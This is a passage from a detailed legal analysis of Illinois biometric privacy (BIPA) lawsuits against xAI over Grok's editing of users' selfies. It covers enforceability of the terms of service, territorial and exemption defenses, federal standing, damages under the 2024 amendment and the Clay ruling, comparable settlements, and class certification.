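The law may differ as well. Freeman applied California contract law as the Ninth Circuit interprets it, and that court tightened its approach in 2025 in *Chabolla v. ClassPass*. Goldman considers Grok's screens clearly deficient now but thinks they might have barely passed before that decision. Illinois courts also ask whether a website gave reasonable notice. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), the Seventh Circuit applied Illinois law and refused to enforce terms because the page did not make clear that clicking a button meant accepting them. An Illinois judge could easily agree with Freeman, but one who expects a reasonable user to notice more could enforce the terms.

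Differences between sign-up screens could also make it harder to pursue the case as a class action. xAI would argue that the judge has to work out which screen each person saw, and that anyone who signed up after a redesign accepted the waiver. The plaintiffs could respond by limiting the class to people who signed up on particular versions, since xAI's records should show which version each person used.

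### If the terms do bind users

If the judge finds that Wilson accepted the terms, xAI would probably ask to move the case to Texas and apply Texas law. That would seriously threaten the BIPA claim, because individuals can't sue under the Texas biometric law.

Judge Rosenstengel refused to enforce a similar clause in the Messenger filter case because California law would eliminate Illinois residents' biometric protections, while applying BIPA would do little harm to California's interests, Cities 92.9 reported. Wilson could make nearly the same argument about Texas law, but he would much rather make it in Illinois. If a federal judge transferred the case under a valid forum-selection clause, a judge in Texas would decide whether BIPA applied, using Texas's rules for choosing between states' laws.

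The class waiver may not be enforceable. In *Kinkel v. Cingular Wireless* (2006), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to enforce one against a customer with a $150 claim because suing alone would have made little financial sense. xAI could reply that a BIPA claim is worth at least $1,000 and that a winning plaintiff can also recover legal fees. Federal law protects class waivers in arbitration agreements from state rules like this, but it doesn't protect xAI's waiver for court cases.

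This makes the new arbitration clause in the terms more important. The April version sent disputes to Texas courts and had no arbitration clause. A version dated October 12, two months after the *Skaggs* ruling, added arbitration as a fallback if the forum-selection clause proves unenforceable, according to ConductAtlas' *xAI Terms of Service*. The October 27 terms keep it. Few people would pursue a $1,000 claim this way, because a retired federal judge would hear each claim individually and privately in Texas, and each side would normally pay its own costs.

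The fallback arbitration clause wouldn't have helped xAI in *Skaggs*, because a user who never agreed to the terms isn't bound by any of them. It would help only against a user who had accepted the terms but persuaded a judge not to enforce the choice of Texas courts.

xAI also says that the new clause applies to pending disputes, whenever the underlying events took place. If Padilla or Wilson kept using Grok after October, the company may argue that they accepted arbitration by doing so. This is one of its weaker arguments. Federal judges can refuse to enforce an arbitration clause that a defendant imposes on members of a proposed class in the middle of a case without telling them about the suit.

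Another problem is that xAI changes its terms by updating the date at the top of the page and treating continued use as acceptance. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, decided two days before *Skaggs*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia, refused to enforce an arbitration clause partly because the company could rewrite it at any time without notifying users. Goldman calls such provisions toxic for an entire contract. The Fourth Circuit was applying Maryland law, but the Fifth Circuit reached a similar result under Texas law in 2012, in a case where a gym chain could change its arbitration policy retroactively.

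Two other terms matter less. The October terms limit xAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. An Illinois judge would probably hesitate to let a company cancel a statutory remedy that way. The terms also give users two years and a day to bring a state-law claim, while BIPA allows five years. The shorter deadline would have excluded few if any image-editing claims when Wilson sued, because xAI had announced less than two years earlier, in December 2024, that image editing was coming.

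### What happened in the Lensa case

In *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, the suit over Lensa's avatars, the court enforced the company's contract. The plaintiffs had accused Prisma of breaking all five of BIPA's main duties. Besides the claims about consent, retention and profit, they alleged that Prisma had sent their face data to outside cloud servers without permission and failed to protect it adequately, according to Knowing Machines.

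Prisma had told users more than xAI appears to. According to the plaintiffs, it said it would delete the data within 24 hours of making the avatars. They argued that the policy in force when they downloaded the app in December 2022 was still too vague. It didn't use the words "biometric" or "facial geometry", and it referred to "face data" after denying that the company collected any. A court's view on that wording would have been useful to both sides in the Grok cases.

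No court decided whether Prisma's Lensa app scanned anyone's face or had valid consent to do so. Prisma's terms required arbitration, and in August 2023 Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted the company's request to send the plaintiffs there. Arbitration is usually private, and there is no known decision on either question.

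## Exemptions, ties to Illinois and the right to sue in federal court

Even if Grok scans faces without valid consent, xAI could win by arguing that the conduct took place outside Illinois, that BIPA exempts the company, or that a federal court can't hear some of the claims. xAI is not known to have raised any of these defenses in the Grok cases.

### Whether the conduct happened in Illinois

An Illinois statute covers only conduct in Illinois unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, and BIPA has no such provision. The test for whether conduct occurred in Illinois comes from *Avery v. State Farm*, a 2005 case in which customers from many states objected to the replacement parts that State Farm paid for after car crashes. The customers' award stood at about $1.06 billion when the case reached the Illinois Supreme Court, according to the opinion on the Illinois Courts website. The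 court threw out the award, holding that customers could use the state's consumer fraud law only if the circumstances of the transaction occurred "primarily and substantially in Illinois". For the out-of-state customers, nearly all of those circumstances had occurred elsewhere, according to a summary on Mondaq.

Those customers from other states lost their claims under Illinois law even though State Farm has its headquarters in Illinois and had devised its policy there. Wilson can use this to argue that a Texas headquarters shouldn't be enough to deny an Illinois user the protection of Illinois law.

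The best precedent for xAI is *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2026), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. People in Illinois had phoned John Hancock, a financial company in Massachusetts. AT&T routed the calls to Amazon's servers in Northern Virginia, and Pindrop, a Georgia company, checked some callers' voices. The plaintiffs complained that the trial judge had focused on where the servers were instead of where the harmed people were. Judge David Porter replied that the emphasis on the servers was "spot on", and the court ruled for Amazon.

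It is unconfirmed where xAI processes Illinois users' selfies. If the servers are in another state, xAI could argue that any scan happened there and that the user's location doesn't matter.

Wilson's answer is that Amazon was much further from the callers than xAI is from its users. According to the trial court's ruling in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (Bibas, 2024), John Hancock chose to use Pindrop, and Amazon never made a voiceprint. The court had earlier let the plaintiffs amend their complaint because they alleged that Amazon dealt with them directly in Illinois, but the evidence later disproved this. The same allegation would be true of xAI and someone who uses the Grok app in Chicago, since xAI receives the photo from a phone in Illinois and sends the edited picture back to it. The missing notice and consent request would also have appeared on that phone.

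Two of the older face cases support Wilson here. In *Rivera*, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had uploaded photos taken in Illinois from an Illinois internet address, and the judge let the case proceed. In *Patel*, the Ninth Circuit thought the legislature probably meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of a company's activity happened elsewhere. Bibas gave these decisions little weight because the judges had ruled before seeing full evidence of where the events took place. The defense is therefore unlikely to end a Grok case on a motion to dismiss, but it could seriously threaten one at summary judgment.

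The Seventh Circuit has not decided how much the location of the servers matters. In *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025), it approved a class of more than 100,000 people who had used Amazon's virtual try-on tool for makeup and glasses "while in Illinois". Judge Michael Scudder's opinion focused on where the users were. But both sides had agreed that class members had to be in Illinois, so the court had no reason to decide whether being there was enough.

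*Svoboda* is more useful on how users can prove their location. The plaintiffs proposed to combine billing addresses, internet addresses and sworn statements. By the lowest estimate from Amazon's location vendor, internet addresses place a phone within 100 kilometers of the right city only 54% of the time, and a phone that close to Chicago could be in Indiana or Wisconsin. Scudder still thought the combined evidence workable, and Amazon could challenge individual claims later. Grok's paying subscribers presumably have billing addresses on file, while some free users may have to rely on an internet address and a sworn statement.

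The Seventh Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider. In March, Amazon told the court that it would take the case to the US Supreme Court, according to Mealey's *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) explains that the Seventh Circuit's Samsung decision protects a company whose software leaves face templates on users' own phones. If the territorial defense also protected any company that sends the data to a server in another state, BIPA would cover few online services except those that process faces in Illinois. A judge may well doubt that the legislature wanted that, and this is probably Wilson's most persuasive reply to *McGoveran*.

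A claim that xAI trained its models on selfies would have a weaker tie to Illinois, because training can take place in another state, months after an upload, and without further contact with the user. In *Vance v. Microsoft*, Illinois residents sued over a collection of face photos that included theirs, which Microsoft had obtained for research. A judge in Washington State ruled for Microsoft in 2022 because the plaintiffs' residence did not show that the relevant conduct happened in Illinois.

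xAI might also argue that courts in Illinois have no power over it at all. This is a separate defense, called lack of personal jurisdiction, and it concerns the company's own contacts with the state. The *McGoveran* plaintiffs first sued in Illinois and lost on this ground in 2020, because the only activity there was their use of their phones. xAI has a harder argument to make, since it offers Grok directly to people in Illinois. It would also have to raise the defense in its first response to the complaint or lose it.

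### The financial exemption

Section 25(c) of BIPA exempts financial institutions that must follow the privacy rules in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law. It also exempts their affiliates.

The exemption covers more than banks. The federal law's definition includes any business whose work the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking, and the Federal Reserve includes identity checks for financial transactions in that category. The Third Circuit therefore held in *McGoveran* that Pindrop was exempt. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed with that reasoning in *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc*, a case about a company that checked callers' voices for the broker Charles Schwab.

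Other rulings on the financial-institution exemption have varied. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) describes a 2020 case in which a federal judge refused, at the motion to dismiss stage, to exempt a fingerprint-system supplier that had called itself a leader in entertainment software. Two years later, another judge exempted Northwestern University because it lends money to students.

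In November 2026, Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI. It argued that its financial services subsidiary exempts it from BIPA, Law360 reports. There is no known ruling on the motion.

Meta's argument probably depends on the word "affiliate", which BIPA doesn't define. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a company's affiliates include any company that controls it, so a parent company would count. The Northwestern ruling may also help Meta, because the judge exempted the university even though the case was about software that monitored students during online exams, which had nothing to do with loans.

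The plaintiffs' best answer is *Cisneros*, in which Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that Nuance was exempt "to the extent that" it authenticated Schwab's customers in financial transactions. If a judge applied the same limit to Meta, the exemption wouldn't cover training an AI model on Instagram photos, which plainly isn't a financial activity. Meta's reading would also let any large company escape BIPA by buying a small lender. The legislature probably exempted financial companies because federal privacy rules already covered their customers' data, and those rules don't protect a photo on Instagram.

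xAI could try the same argument. X, which xAI bought in 2025, set up a subsidiary called X Payments that obtained money transmitter licenses in dozens of states. If that business is still in the same corporate group, a ruling for Meta would give xAI an obvious reason to claim the exemption. The argument looks weak after *Cisneros*, but it could end the whole case, so the Grok plaintiffs should watch Meta's motion closely.

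xAI may still be able to claim the section 25(c) exemption even if its first filing doesn't mention it. Nuance relied on section 25(c) only after its case was under way, and the Seventh Circuit held that it had not waived the exemption.

BIPA also exempts contractors working for Illinois state agencies or local governments. That exemption wouldn't apply to someone who asks Grok for a headshot.

### The health care exemption

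BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier excludes information captured from "a patient in a health care setting". It also excludes information collected, used or stored for health care treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy.

Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses that it says relieve eye strain from screens, has relied on both exclusions. Its website once had a virtual try-on tool that scanned customers' faces to show how the frames would look. In August 2024 an Illinois appeals court held that someone trying on nonprescription sunglasses online isn't a patient in a health care setting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Privacy Law Doesn’t Include Nonprescription Eyewear* (2024). In a separate federal suit, Gunnar argued that it had collected the data for treatment, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

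The Seventh Circuit revived that suit in July 2026, in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*. Easterbrook faulted the trial judge for accepting without evidence that the glasses relieve eye strain. Even if they do, the face data served to show customers how they would look, which seemed "aesthetic, not medical". The exclusion also refers to health care under HIPAA, and nothing in the complaint showed that Gunnar followed HIPAA's rules. Easterbrook left open whether the exclusion applies, because evidence might show that the tool improves the fit of prescription glasses. Quarles reads the decision to mean that the exclusion depends on the purpose of the data, not on whether the product has some connection to health.

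The health care exemption is nearly useless to xAI. Professional headshots and haircut advice concern appearance rather than health. xAI's best example would be a user who uploads a picture of a rash and asks what it is. But HIPAA mainly binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, and a general chatbot answering a member of the public is normally none of these.

### Which claims a federal court can hear

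The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. This requirement is called standing, and a company's breach of a statute doesn't always satisfy it. Under *Rosenbach*, people can sue under BIPA in Illinois state courts without having suffered harm beyond the violation itself, but a federal judge has to check each claim for a concrete injury.

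The main decision on the right to sue in federal court is *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020). Christine Bryant bought food at work from vending machines that read her fingerprint, and the company that ran them had not given her the written notice or obtained the release that BIPA requires. The Seventh Circuit held that she had standing under section 15(b), because the company had denied her the information she needed to decide whether to hand over her fingerprint. It held that she lacked standing under section 15(a) to sue over the company's failure to publish a retention policy, because the company owed that duty to the public and she alleged no particular harm to herself.

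xAI might argue that a person who chose to upload a selfie wasn't injured. *Bryant* is a strong answer, since she used the machines willingly too.

*Fox v. Dakkota*, decided later that year, allowed a different kind of claim under section 15(a). Raven Fox's employer had scanned her hand for a time clock and allegedly kept the data after she left the job. The Seventh Circuit held that unlawfully keeping someone's biometric data is a concrete injury. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2021), it also found standing for a disclosure claim under section 15(d). That same year, it found no standing in *Thornley v. Clearview AI* for a section 15(c) claim by plaintiffs who had deliberately alleged nothing beyond the violation itself.

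| Claim | Standing in the Seventh Circuit | What it might look like with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a), no published retention policy | No, without a particular harm (*Bryant*) | xAI has no public schedule for deleting templates |
| 15(a), keeping data unlawfully | Yes (*Fox*) | xAI keeps a template after finishing a headshot |
| 15(b), no notice or release | Yes (*Bryant*) | Grok scans a selfie without written consent |
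| 15(c), profiting from data | No, without a particular harm (*Thornley*) | xAI sells access to templates |
| 15(d), disclosure | Yes (*Cothron*) | xAI gives templates to an outside contractor |

Padilla alleges that xAI both collected and kept faceprints without written consent, so his main claims appear to belong in federal court. If the evidence showed that Grok deleted everything within a second, his retention claim would fail, but the consent claim would still belong there.

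In *Cisneros*, Easterbrook raised a new doubt about retention claims. As far as he could see, Nuance's voice data could confirm a caller's identity but couldn't be used to imitate the caller. He questioned whether a company injures anyone by keeping data that would be harmless if it leaked, but decided the case on other grounds. xAI could make the same argument about face templates, but it would be less convincing because researchers have rebuilt recognizable faces from templates, and a thief could also compare stolen templates with named photos.

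Meta also argued in November that the plaintiffs can't show that it used their specific photos, according to Law360. This is partly a question of standing, since Meta can't have injured someone whose picture it never used. The argument is weak against a person who knows which selfie Grok edited, but it could matter if Wilson or Padilla also claimed that xAI trained on their selfies. A general statement in a privacy policy may not be enough to support that claim. In the Samsung case, the plaintiffs cited the company's statement in its policy that it "may collect" biometrics, but the Seventh Circuit considered this too speculative to show that the photo app did so, Mayer Brown reports.

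### Why a failed claim may return to state court

A plaintiff without standing cannot pursue his claim in federal court, but he can still pursue it elsewhere. If he started in state court and the defendant moved the case to federal court, the federal judge has to send the claim back. If he started in federal court, the judge dismisses the claim without prejudice, which means he can refile it in state court.

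A company that moves a case to federal court has to show that the plaintiff has standing. In *Bryant*, the company therefore argued that the plaintiff had suffered a real injury, while she argued that she hadn't. xAI would be in the same position if Wilson sued in state court and the company moved the case to federal court. Federal law allows this for most class actions worth more than $5 million if at least one class member is from a different state than the defendant.

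xAI might then find itself defending two cases. The consent claim would stay in federal court, while a claim about the missing retention policy could go back to a state judge. To avoid the expense, plaintiffs sometimes drop the weaker claims, and defendants sometimes decide not to move the case at all.

A plaintiff also has to be careful about what he leaves in the federal complaint. In *McGoveran*, the judge dismissed a disclosure claim without prejudice because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged enough facts, and they took it to state court. They then repeated the claim in their amended federal complaint without fixing it. The judge dismissed it again, this time with prejudice, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal.

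It has recently become harder for some people who have suffered no harm to sue in Illinois state court. In November 2025 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against a customer who had sued Walgreens under a federal law because her receipt showed too many digits of her card number. It held that she needed a concrete injury because the federal law did not expressly give people like her a right to sue without one. In May 2026 a Cook County judge applied the ruling to a suit over a debt collector's envelope showing a barcode and a QR code, according to Orrick's *Illinois court extends state supreme court FCRA standing ruling* (2026). Returning to state court after losing on standing in federal court now succeeds less often, as The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Illinois Supreme Court Tightens Standing for No‑Injury Consumer Claims* (2026) explains.

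This change should not affect BIPA claims, because section 20 expressly gives people a right to sue. Wilson could probably still pursue in state court any claim that a federal judge refused to hear for lack of standing, unless the Illinois Supreme Court reconsiders *Rosenbach*.

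## What the case could cost xAI

If xAI loses, the amount it owes will depend mainly on the size of the class. BIPA gives each winning plaintiff a fixed sum, and since 2024 the number of times a company scanned the same person has largely stopped affecting the total. A class of 100,000 Grok users could in theory recover $100 million to $500 million for xAI's failure to get consent, though most companies have settled BIPA cases for a small fraction of the maximum.

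### What a winning plaintiff can recover

Section 20 of the law (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/20*) sets statutory damages, which are fixed sums, at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Someone with a larger actual loss can recover that instead, but an edited selfie rarely costs anyone money. The court can also award legal fees and expert witness costs, and issue orders. It is unconfirmed which of these Wilson is asking for.

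The Act doesn't define "negligently", "recklessly" or "intentionally". In ordinary legal usage, a company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, and reckless if it knows of a serious risk and carries on regardless. It is less clear whether a company commits an intentional violation only if it intends to break the law, or whether intending to collect the data is enough. The Act sets no fixed sum for a violation that wasn't at least negligent, so xAI could lose on the question of consent and still argue that it owes no damages.

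Much would depend on what Grok computes. If xAI's engineers added a face recognition model that computes templates, the company could hardly claim ignorance, because Illinois residents had already filed thousands of BIPA suits and Meta shows its own users a notice about face embeddings. If Grok computes only general embeddings, xAI can say that no court had called those a scan. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't recklessly violate the federal credit reporting law if its reading of an unclear provision was reasonable. A judge could easily find that ruling persuasive even though it concerns a different statute, so $5,000 per person seems unlikely if the plaintiffs can prove only general embeddings.

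Padilla's suit put xAI on notice in October 2026. The plaintiffs could argue that any scans since then were reckless, even if earlier ones were only negligent. xAI would reply that disagreeing with a complaint doesn't make a company reckless.

A court order might require xAI to show a notice, collect releases and delete any templates it had kept, which would be cheap for a chatbot company. An order to delete a model trained on unlawfully collected face data would cost far more. The Federal Trade Commission obtained one in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company, under federal consumer protection law. No court is known to have issued such an order under BIPA, and one would make little sense unless the plaintiffs proved that xAI had trained a model on their face data.

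### How the count of violations changed

For about eighteen months, a company's liability under BIPA could depend more on the number of scans than on the number of people scanned. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where she scanned her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. White Castle argued that she had sued too late, because any claim arose with her first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed, ruling by four votes to three in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises "with every scan or transmission", as quoted by the law firm Benesch.

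This saved Cothron's claim but multiplied the possible damages. Someone who scans a finger twice a day for 250 working days makes 500 scans a year, which could mean damages of $500,000 at the lower level and $2.5 million at the higher one. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) explains that the court acknowledged this estimate but considered excessive damages a problem for the legislature. The court declined to reconsider in July 2023, according to the National Law Review.

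White Castle never paid anything close to $17 billion. It settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker.

The court had also noted that under section 20 a winning party "may" recover damages, so a judge doesn't have to award the full amount. In *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, a jury had found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each truck driver, and the award, at $5,000 each, came to $228 million. After *Cothron*, the trial judge threw out the award because damages were discretionary. BNSF later settled for $75 million.

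The legislature amended the law less than a year and a half after *Cothron*, as Password Protected's *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026) recounts. Under the amendment, which took effect on August 2, 2024, repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation of section 15(b), for which that person can get "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies under section 15(d) when a company repeatedly discloses the same data to the same recipient.

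### The Seventh Circuit's ruling on older cases

The amendment didn't specify whether it covered suits already pending, and federal trial judges disagreed. In John Gregg's suit over a biometric time clock, the judge first applied the amendment, which reduced Gregg's claim below the $75,000 that federal courts normally require in an individual case under state law. The judge reversed that decision in March 2025, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*.

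The Seventh Circuit heard Gregg's case with two others. In one, Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that Union Pacific had made him scan his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, his claim alone would come to $7.5 million. At the hearing in February 2026, a judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

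The label mattered because Illinois courts treat substantive and procedural amendments differently when the legislature hasn't specified their timing. A substantive change, which alters people's rights and duties, applies only to later events. A procedural change can apply to pending cases, and Illinois courts count changes to remedies as procedural. On April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, the Seventh Circuit held that the amendment was a change to remedies and covered all three suits.

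Chief Judge Michael Brennan's opinion relied largely on where the legislature had put the new language. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes that the legislature amended section 20, on damages, and left the duties in section 15 unchanged. The plaintiffs argued that *Cothron* supported their position. Brennan answered that *Cothron* decided when a claim arises, mainly for filing deadlines, and not how many awards a plaintiff must receive. Because BIPA damages were already discretionary, the amendment took away nothing the plaintiffs had been guaranteed.

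In *Clay*, the Seventh Circuit predicted how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide the question, and the state court is free to disagree. No ruling on it from the Illinois Supreme Court was known by early December 2026. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, written after *Clay*, reports that the state's appellate courts hadn't addressed the question either.

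This should matter little to Wilson. Grok couldn't interpret pictures until October 2024, two months after the amendment took effect, so the limit covers users' selfies whether or not it is retroactive. If the Illinois Supreme Court rejected *Clay*, workers with old fingerprint claims could gain a great deal, but Grok users' position wouldn't change.

### What the limit means for Grok users

Suppose Anna uploads 50 selfies and asks Grok to edit each one, Grok scans her face each time by the same method, and xAI never gets a written release. She could have sought 50 awards under *Cothron*, but she can get only one under the amendment.

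The table also shows a hypothetical class of 100,000 people who each did the same. There is no known count of Illinois residents who have uploaded selfies to Grok, but 100,000 is plausible because the Amazon virtual try-on class has more members than that.

| Claim | Negligent ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, one award per scan | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Anna, current law | $1,000 | $5,000 |
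| 100,000 users, one award per scan | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| 100,000 users, current law | $100 million | $500 million |
| 100,000 users, current law, plus disclosure to one contractor | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 100,000 users, current law, plus disclosure to two contractors | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

Under current law, the number of selfies a person uploaded doesn't affect the damages, so the size of the class matters much more than how often its members used Grok. A large class can still lead to enormous damages. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against certification of the class in the Photos case. The $32.5 billion is the total if 6.5 million people each receive a single award of $5,000.

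A small class could have trouble staying in federal court. To exceed the $5 million minimum for class actions, it would need more than 5,000 people at $1,000 each, or more than 1,000 at $5,000. Duffy and colleagues expect *Clay* to reopen the question of whether some smaller cases meet that minimum. Wilson probably won't have this problem unless his class is very narrow or the judge thinks it can't recover $5,000 per person.

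### Claims that could add to the total

The limit applies to the "same method of collection", and the Act doesn't define "method". Anna might ask Grok whether a haircut suits her, then ask it for a headshot the next day. If Grok analyzes the first picture with one program and edits the second with another, her lawyers could argue that xAI used two methods and owes two awards. They could argue the same if xAI replaced one image model with another while she was using Grok, or if a safety filter made its own template.

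A judge should be wary of this argument because software companies update their products often, and if every update counted as a new method, the limit would protect very few of them. A plaintiff would have a better case for a second award if two programs measured their face in different ways and for different purposes.

A disclosure claim could increase the damages, though Padilla isn't known to allege any disclosure. If xAI sent everyone's template to an outside contractor without consent, each person could seek one award for the missing release and another for the disclosure, which would double the total. The limit on disclosure claims applies to each recipient separately, so a second contractor would add a third award, but sending the same template to the same contractor again would add nothing. This assumes that xAI disclosed a template and not just the photograph.

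Lawyers also disagree about whether a person can recover separately under different parts of section 15. Duffy and colleagues point out that the amendment doesn't expressly limit recovery for breaking the rules on retention, profit or security. Benesch summarizes the limit as one recovery per person for each type of violation. xAI could cite a broader sentence in *Clay*, quoted in Wernick's *7th Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Remedy Applies Retroactively*, which describes a plaintiff with thousands of claims under section 15 as entitled to one recovery at most. Two of the three plaintiffs in *Clay* had sued under sections 15(a), (b) and (d), according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, so xAI could argue that the judges had several kinds of claim in mind.

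Duffy and colleagues have the better reading. The amendment mentions only sections 15(b) and 15(d), and it gives each its own limit, which would be an odd way to write a single limit for everything. *Clay* addressed whether the amendment covered old cases, not how to combine different claims. But a judge could agree that a second award was possible and still decline to grant it. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) argues that *Clay* strengthens companies' case that the damages are discretionary.

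### What other companies have paid

The largest consumer settlements involved software that grouped, tagged, altered or searched for faces. The figures below are approximate.

| Company and year of approval | Total | Class size | Payment per claimant | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | $650 million | 6.9 million | $400 | Face templates for suggesting tags in photos |
| Google Photos, 2022 | $100 million | Unconfirmed | $95 | Face templates for grouping photos |
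| TikTok, 2022 | $92 million | 89 million nationwide, including 1.4 million in Illinois | $167 in Illinois, $28 elsewhere | Video effects and alleged analysis of users' faces |
| Snapchat, 2022 | $35 million | 3.8 million | Unconfirmed | Lenses and filters that alter faces |
| Clearview AI, 2025 | 23% stake in the company, then worth $52 million | People across the US whose faces were in its database | Depends on the value of the stake | Face search engine |

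Payments to claimants can overstate a settlement's size per class member, because most class members never file a claim. Facebook's settlement came to about $94 per class member before lawyers' fees, but claimants received about $400 each after fees because fewer than a quarter of the class filed.

For xAI, a better measure is the settlement total divided by the number of people in the class. That was about $9 per person for Snapchat, $94 for Facebook and $1,600 for BNSF. For a class of 100,000, those rates would mean about $900,000, $9.4 million and $160 million, a range too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

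The settlement amounts differ for several reasons. Facebook settled after a federal appeals court had upheld certification of the class, and its software matched faces, so it had weak arguments against both class certification and the claim that it scanned faces. The judge also rejected its first offer of $550 million. BNSF had already lost a trial. TikTok's payment covered claims under other privacy laws and users in every state. Clearview couldn't afford a large cash settlement, so it gave the class a share of its future value, which may be worth a lot or nothing.

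Snap's case over Snapchat is probably the closest comparison. Snap said that its lenses could find a nose or an eye but could not identify anyone, and xAI would say roughly the same about an editor that uses only landmarks. Snap also had an arbitration clause, and in March 2022 the Seventh Circuit ruled that another user's BIPA suit against the company had to go to arbitration. Those two defenses may well be why Snap paid so little per person. Grok's terms would protect xAI less than Snap's terms protected Snap if other judges agree with the California ruling on Grok's sign-up screens.

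The law has also changed since most of these deals. Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snap all settled before *Cothron*, when companies had to allow for the chance that courts would count scans rather than people. That risk is now gone for consent claims like Wilson's, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect *Clay* to push settlements down. The effect will probably be largest in time clock cases, where each worker had hundreds of scans, and smaller for an app that many people try once or twice.

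### Whether Grok users can sue as a class

Without a class, Wilson's claim is probably worth $1,000 to $5,000 plus legal fees, which is negligible for xAI. Most of the money at stake therefore depends on whether the court certifies a class.

Many of the questions have the same answer for all users, including which programs run on an uploaded photo, whether any of them scans a face, whether xAI keeps the result and how careful the company was. An expert who studied Grok's code could answer the technical ones for everyone, provided that the class covered a period when the software didn't change much. Under *Cothron*, the parties might also have had to count each person's scans, but since the 2024 amendment, a judge can award every member the same amount without looking at how often they used Grok.

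Differences in what people uploaded and requested will be a bigger problem for the class. People upload group pictures, drawings, pets and photos of celebrities as well as selfies, and some ask for a written answer instead of an edited image. Padilla asked for new images, so xAI could argue that his claim isn't typical of people who only wanted written answers. A judge could limit the class to people who asked for edited selfies, or create a subclass for each kind of request. If 40,000 people in the imaginary class of 100,000 had only asked for written answers, leaving them out would reduce the range to between $60 million and $300 million.

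A workable class definition would use facts that xAI's records can show, such as an Illinois billing address and a request to edit an uploaded photo between two dates, along with a sworn statement that the photo was a selfie taken or uploaded in Illinois. Federal judges in Illinois reject definitions such as "everyone whose face Grok unlawfully scanned." Nobody would know who belonged to that class until the case was over, and if xAI won, the class would have no members and the ruling would bind no one.

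Users also saw different sign-up screens and terms, but a recent ruling suggests that such differences don't have to prevent a court from certifying a class. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that a federal judge in Illinois certified classes of workers against Universal Intermodal, a defendant in one of the three *Clay* appeals, even though some members might have signed consent forms. The judge could later remove any who had.

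xAI's terms could do more damage than a consent form. A signed form defeats one worker's claim, but an enforceable class waiver or arbitration clause could keep every user who accepted it out of the class. If most Illinois users had validly accepted one, the class might consist mainly of people who used Grok without an account or signed up through a screen that a judge considered too unclear. xAI might then face only a few individual claims from everyone else.

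Residence should be a smaller obstacle after the Seventh Circuit's ruling on Amazon's try-on tool. A claim that xAI trained its models on users' face data would be harder to certify. Meta's argument that the plaintiffs can't show it used their specific photos could also be used against a class, because whether a person's photos were used might vary from one member to the next. If xAI has no record of which selfies went into training, the plaintiffs might have to drop that claim to proceed as a class.
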